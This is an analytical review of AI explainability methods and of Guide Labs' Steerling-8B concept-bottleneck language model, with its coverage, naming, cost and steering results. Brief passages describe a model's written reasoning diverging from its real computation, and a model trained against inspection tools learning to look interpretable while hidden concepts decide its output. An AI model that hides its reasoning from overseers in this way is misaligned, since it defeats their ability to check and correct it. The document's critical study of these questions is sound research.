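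A gradient can fail to agree with what a model relies on. Suppose a hospital tag adds 3 to a model's "arthritis" score as long as the tag is legible. Dimming the tag very slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient at its pixels is zero, which seems to imply that the tag doesn't matter. But erasing the tag lowers the score by 3. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, while an engineer checking whether the model relies on the tag needs to know the effect of removing it.

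Methods that black out part of an image or delete a word directly measure how a large change to the input affects the output, but the measurement can be invalid. If no training image contained a black square, adding one may change the output for reasons unrelated to what it covers.

The report also objects that explanations from the remaining methods may not match what the model computes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. It can detect information about gender, for example, even if the model doesn't use that information and removing it would change nothing. Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild the model's activity, but they can do so using features that play no part in its computation. On some benchmarks, partly random autoencoders score nearly as well as fully trained ones. A language model's written reasoning may be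 a sensible argument for an answer that it computed in some other way, because ordinary training doesn't require the text to match the computation.

These are good reasons to doubt an explanation, but they don't show that it is wrong. Agreement can hold even if nobody trained the model for it, and you can often check by making the change and looking at the output. In the example above, running the model once with the tag erased would show that the gradient was wrong. But it is hard to know which change to try, and people in the 2022 study failed for the same reason.

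Validity isn't always necessary either. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well. The covered X-rays are presumably nothing like the training data, but the test still reveals a serious fault, because those classifiers must be able to get their answers from other parts of the image.

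Another problem, raised by Madsen and colleagues, is that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same input, even if every explanation is faithful. If every arthritic knee in a dataset had both a narrowed joint and a hospital tag, one model might learn to use the joint and another the tag, and both would get every case right. The explanation would then depend on which model training happened to produce.

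This isn't really an objection for someone auditing a model. Each explanation is true of its own model, and the hospital needs to know which model it has bought. The objection matters more if people act on an explanation as though it were a fact about the world, as a rejected loan applicant might after asking what to change. Guide Labs' remedy is to decide on the list of concepts, and how to calculate their contributions, before training. This would make two models easier to compare, but they could still rely on different concepts.

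### How strong is the case against post-hoc methods?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a similar case before Adebayo did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that an explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. Her argument applies to explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but not to narrower ones such as "erasing the tag lowers the score by 3", which can be exactly right. Adebayo's agreement condition requires only the narrower kind.

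Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the proprietary score that Adebayo audited in 2017. A stand-in model that includes race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race, a criticism Rudin made of ProPublica's analysis that also applies to Adebayo's audit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Rudin usually wants the model's form to be constrained so that people can understand it, while Adebayo accepts billions of parameters as long as certain explanations are reliable.

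The "tea leaves" verdict in Adebayo's essay is broader than his results support. He backs it with fifteen attribution methods that still give plausible pictures after he randomizes a network's last layer. But in his 2018 tests, the gradient maps did change with the weights, and in 2020 most methods highlighted the planted backgrounds, such as a bamboo forest. In 2023, his influence functions were better than the alternatives at finding wrong labels. Guide Labs makes a stronger claim on its team page, where it describes the explanations of ordinary models as "mostly unrelated" to how they make decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result.

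Planted faults may also be a poor guide to real ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that the tests then available might not carry over to real use. The best defence of post-hoc methods therefore comes from faults that nobody planted. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues reported several such faults in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) Three of these researchers had helped invent LRP, one version of which failed Adebayo's randomization test in 2020.

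They built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model that others had trained on a large collection of medical images. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. They then used an extension of LRP that shows which pairs of features make the model treat two images as similar. For X-rays of COVID patients, the similarity came from text annotations on the images. This helped explain why the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two data sources. Sorting the errors by source would also have revealed the problem, but the explanation didn't require anyone to know the sources.

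Another of their cases is harder to reconcile with Adebayo's critique, because people can't easily see the signal. It concerns a simple system that spots defective products by comparing photos of them with photos of sound ones. LRP maps showed that part of its score came from irrelevant background pixels. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back, which leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP score each frequency. They found that most of the background's contribution came from very fine detail. If the system relied on that detail, smoothing it away should hurt performance. When they switched to a smoother way of resizing the photos, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

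Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a newer success, this time with a language model. Adebayo's position allows for all of these successes. The 2026 report calls post-hoc tools useful and accepts that each can work in principle, but says that nothing in ordinary training guarantees they will. Judging by the 2022 study, he would probably answer the defective-products case by saying that finding the problem took experts who thought to look at frequencies and then ran a separate experiment to make sure. An engineer with a saliency map and no suspicions might well have approved the system. That is a good argument against relying on the map alone, but a company could also respond by hiring the experts and running the experiment.

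## Can a language model be trained to explain its own outputs?

Adebayo's alternative to post-hoc explanation builds on the concept bottleneck, a layer that represents a model's internal state as concepts before the model computes its output. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed it for classifiers in 2020. Such a classifier might score a knee X-ray for concepts such as "narrowed joint", then use only those scores to grade the arthritis. Its developers need labels for both the concepts and the grades. If the second step is linear, the grade is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a doctor can see how much each concept added.

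A short list of concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but a model needs more information than that to write a paragraph. In 2024, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues published *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, which adds a second channel for unlabelled information alongside the concepts, and a penalty that discourages the two channels from encoding the same thing. They showed that people can control the model's output by changing the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) then put a concept layer into a language model that generates proteins. This model also needed a part for information outside the known concepts, because those concepts alone could not adequately represent the range of possible outputs.

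*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a concept bottleneck to generative models that have already been trained. It reports training 4 to 15 times faster than an earlier approach and steering that works 25% better on average, with few or no concept labels. Madsen and colleagues argue that constraints work best while a model is first forming its representations, because later training has to rearrange what is already there. That is plausible, but they don't test it against a model whose concept layer was added after training.

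### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. To train it, the company needed text with concept labels, and no existing set of concepts was broad enough. Its labelling system, Atlas, had a language model suggest tags for 44 million short passages. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine. Guide Labs added short fixed lists of other labels, including about 80 tones of voice, which brought the total to 33,732. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

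The labels are rough. Another language model rated how relevant they were to new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present", and the average was 2.94.

At each position in a text, Steerling-8B's 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. An ordinary language model turns this list directly into a score for every token it could output. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

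$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i .$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, adds up the labelled concepts. Each has a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, does the same for about 101,000 concepts without labels, which the model forms for itself. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever is left. The last step of the model is linear, so the score $s$ of a token splits in the same way:

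$$s = s_{\text{known}} + s_{\text{unknown}} + s_{\text{residual}} .$$

Each term is the dot product of one of the three parts with the token's output weights (the sum of the products of their matching numbers). If "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.5, and the dot product of its direction with the weights for "olive" is 4, the concept adds exactly 2 to the score of "olive".

This exactness is less impressive than it sounds. The residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would still be exact if the concepts were random numbers. What matters is how much of the score the concepts carry and whether their names are right. Guide Labs adds three terms to the training objective to encourage both:

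- The concept loss rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. A label only says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its activations at different tokens into one probability, $1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.64.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, which shrinks the residual. Training also drops parts of the residual at random, so that the model relies on it less.
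- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts.

Steerling-8B is also a diffusion language model, which means it is trained to restore random tokens that have been hidden behind masks. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in step by step. A mask therefore becomes a familiar signal that information is missing, so masking a word to see whether it mattered doesn't give the model a strange input.

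Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if specified explanations of it meet five conditions. They also use two of these, agreement and validity, to criticise post-hoc methods. The other three are nativeness (the variables in the explanation are used to compute the output), interpretation (the descriptions of those variables are accurate) and coverage (the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest).

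### How much do the concepts carry?

Guide Labs measures coverage with a score called concept contribution, which ignores the signs of the three terms:

$$\frac{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}| + |s_{\text{residual}}|} .$$

Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 11/12, or about 92%, but the net score is 2, and the residual supplies half of it. So the residual can matter a lot to the result even when the concept contribution is high.

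Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second phase on a different mix of text, and 0.893 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. These scores combine known and unknown concepts, but the unknown ones come out of training without names. Researchers have to work out what those concepts mean afterwards, much as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The share of the output that Steerling-8B explains in human terms could therefore be a good deal lower than 0.876.

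Guide Labs' earlier design had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) wrote that every prediction must go through concepts. In a later trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out the residual raised concept contribution to 1 but hurt performance. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% (guessing would get 25%). Guide Labs kept the residual, and its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is reassuring, but the trial model that never had a residual learned less.

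Guide Labs ran a small study with people to test whether the concepts' names make sense. In the first part, nine annotators tried to name 100 sampled concepts, seeing only a list of the words most typical of passages with each concept. They found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and rated 17% of the lists as incoherent. In the second part, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.98 for Atlas's names, 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

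The study shows that Atlas is good at naming groups of passages. It doesn't test whether the variable that Steerling-8B ties to a name represents the same thing, which is what the interpretation condition requires. Another measure comes closer to testing this, by having a language model rate how well the tokens that each known concept boosts most match the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 after mid-training, where 4 means that the tokens mostly represent the concept.

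### What does it cost?

Guide Labs claims that interpretability adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model. To test this, the team trained small diffusion models and autoregressive ones (which write one token after another), with and without the concept layer. With extra compute, the models with the layer improved at least as fast as those without it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of the concept set's fixed size. The set takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models more than large ones.

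The evidence covers a narrower range of compute than the headline claim of "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The compute budgets for the small models with concepts range from $10^{19}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used far more, but Guide Labs reports no matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, which would be the most direct way to measure how much the concepts hurt performance. Instead, the team extrapolated from the small models and predicted a loss of 2.61, against an actual 2.72 (lower is better). This is a decent forecast of how well a large interpretable model will perform, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have performed without the concepts.

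The other comparison is with open models of similar size. These are average benchmark scores from Madsen and colleagues, with seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones:

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
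| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The base model is about 11% below the average of its peers, which is respectable given how little compute it used. After instruction tuning, the gap grows to 26%. Madsen and colleagues say the base model beats models trained with comparable compute. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is probably the fairest comparison because it is also a masked diffusion model of the same size. LLaDA is ahead by 10 points before instruction tuning and by 21 after it.

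The concepts may not account for all of the model's weak scores. Madsen and colleagues trace several to ordinary mistakes, such as masking too many tokens late in pretraining and including too little mathematics and code. Mid-training raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30% to 46%. But there is no otherwise identical model trained without the concepts, so nobody can say how much of the remaining gap comes from them.

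### Does steering work?

Since each concept has its own direction, Guide Labs can steer the model by adding that direction to its internal state. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, presents this as a way to control what the model writes "without retraining or prompt engineering". But in the company's own test, prompting did better at first. The team picked 72 concepts at random and tried to get each one into a passage, either by describing it in the prompt or by steering. A language model then rated the passages from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read:

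| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but made the text worse, and about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute these problems to the model never having encountered an injected concept in training, so steering failed their own validity condition. When they injected concepts during mid-training and trained the model to respond to them, steering improved and almost reached the pretrained model's score for prompting. They give no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which may well follow prompts better too, so there is no evidence yet that steering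 has caught up with prompting.

The exact sum doesn't predict what steering will do, either. It gives the effect of changing a concept's activation at the bottleneck while everything else stays the same. Guide Labs steers by adding the concept's direction in earlier layers, and later layers can respond in ways the sum doesn't cover.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing concepts, or copying the activations behind "I cannot help with that", cut harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of harmful prompts. The company says this beats finetuning on 10,000 examples, but the finetuned model was a LLaMA, so the difference could come from the model instead of the method. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the method would spoil harmless answers. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

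### What the explanations leave out

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers that produce $h$, and the small networks that turn $h$ into activations, are as opaque as the layers of any other language model. In a medical model built this way, the concept "arthritis" might activate whenever an X-ray has a certain hospital's tag on it. The explanation would correctly show that "arthritis" raised the score for the diagnosis, but it would not reveal the role of the tag. Madsen and colleagues accept that most of the model stays unexplained and promise reliable answers only to specified questions. They can also ask which parts of the input activated a concept, but they need Integrated Gradients to answer that.

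Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients to score input words too, even though it is one of the methods whose pictures Adebayo criticised in 2018. The company responds that the baseline matters more than the algorithm. Its version starts from the mask, which the model was trained on, instead of a blank image or a list of zeros. This is a real improvement, but Madsen and colleagues go too far when they describe the whole path from mask to word as familiar to the model, because training doesn't include the blends between the two. A simpler check would be to mask one word, run the model again and see how much the score changes, which is how they define input attribution. Their four interpretability measures all concern concepts, so they don't show how well the Integrated Gradients scores predict that change.

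Claims about training data have been looser. The release announcement promised to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them, and MIT News quotes a TechCrunch article saying that every token "can be traced back to its origins". Steerling-8B actually provides a similarity search, which converts a passage of output into a list of numbers and looks for training passages with similar lists. In one of Guide Labs' own examples, a sentence about Barack Obama being the 44th president brings up passages about Abraham Lincoln. Those passages are similar to the sentence, but the model would hardly have learned about Obama from them.

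Madsen and colleagues say they claim similarity, not cause, because estimating influence is intractable at this scale. They argue that the results reflect similarity as the model represents it if the search uses the same internal representation as the prediction. But their index comes from a different model, and a third network translates between the two, so the design doesn't guarantee even this weaker claim.

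Another problem is that a concept can carry information its name doesn't reveal. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be exactly right, but its name would be misleading. Their main defence is to replace some of the model's activations with the true labels during training, which leaves less room for hidden information. In a small trial, phasing out this replacement completely during pretraining cut the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Steerling-8B kept the replacement throughout pretraining and phased it out during mid-training, and its concepts still matched their names well.

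The independence loss keeps the known and unknown parts separate, but it can't show whether "sports" contains gender. The loss also rose from 1.546 to 2.863 after instruction tuning, so the two parts overlap more.

A forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, calls the model "an obvious example of The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The broader worry is that the model learns to look interpretable while the concepts it displays have no effect on its decisions.

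Guide Labs' design answers part of this. The concepts feed directly into the output score, so they do affect it, and the steering results show that adding a concept can change the text. However, the model could label its text correctly with known concepts while the unknown ones determined most of the output, and a pooled concept contribution of 0.876 would not reveal this.

All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) gives an outside account of Steerling-8B's architecture and translates it into 33 lines of code, but doesn't test how the model behaves. The weights are public, so other researchers could delete the known concepts, keep everything else and measure how much worse the model gets.
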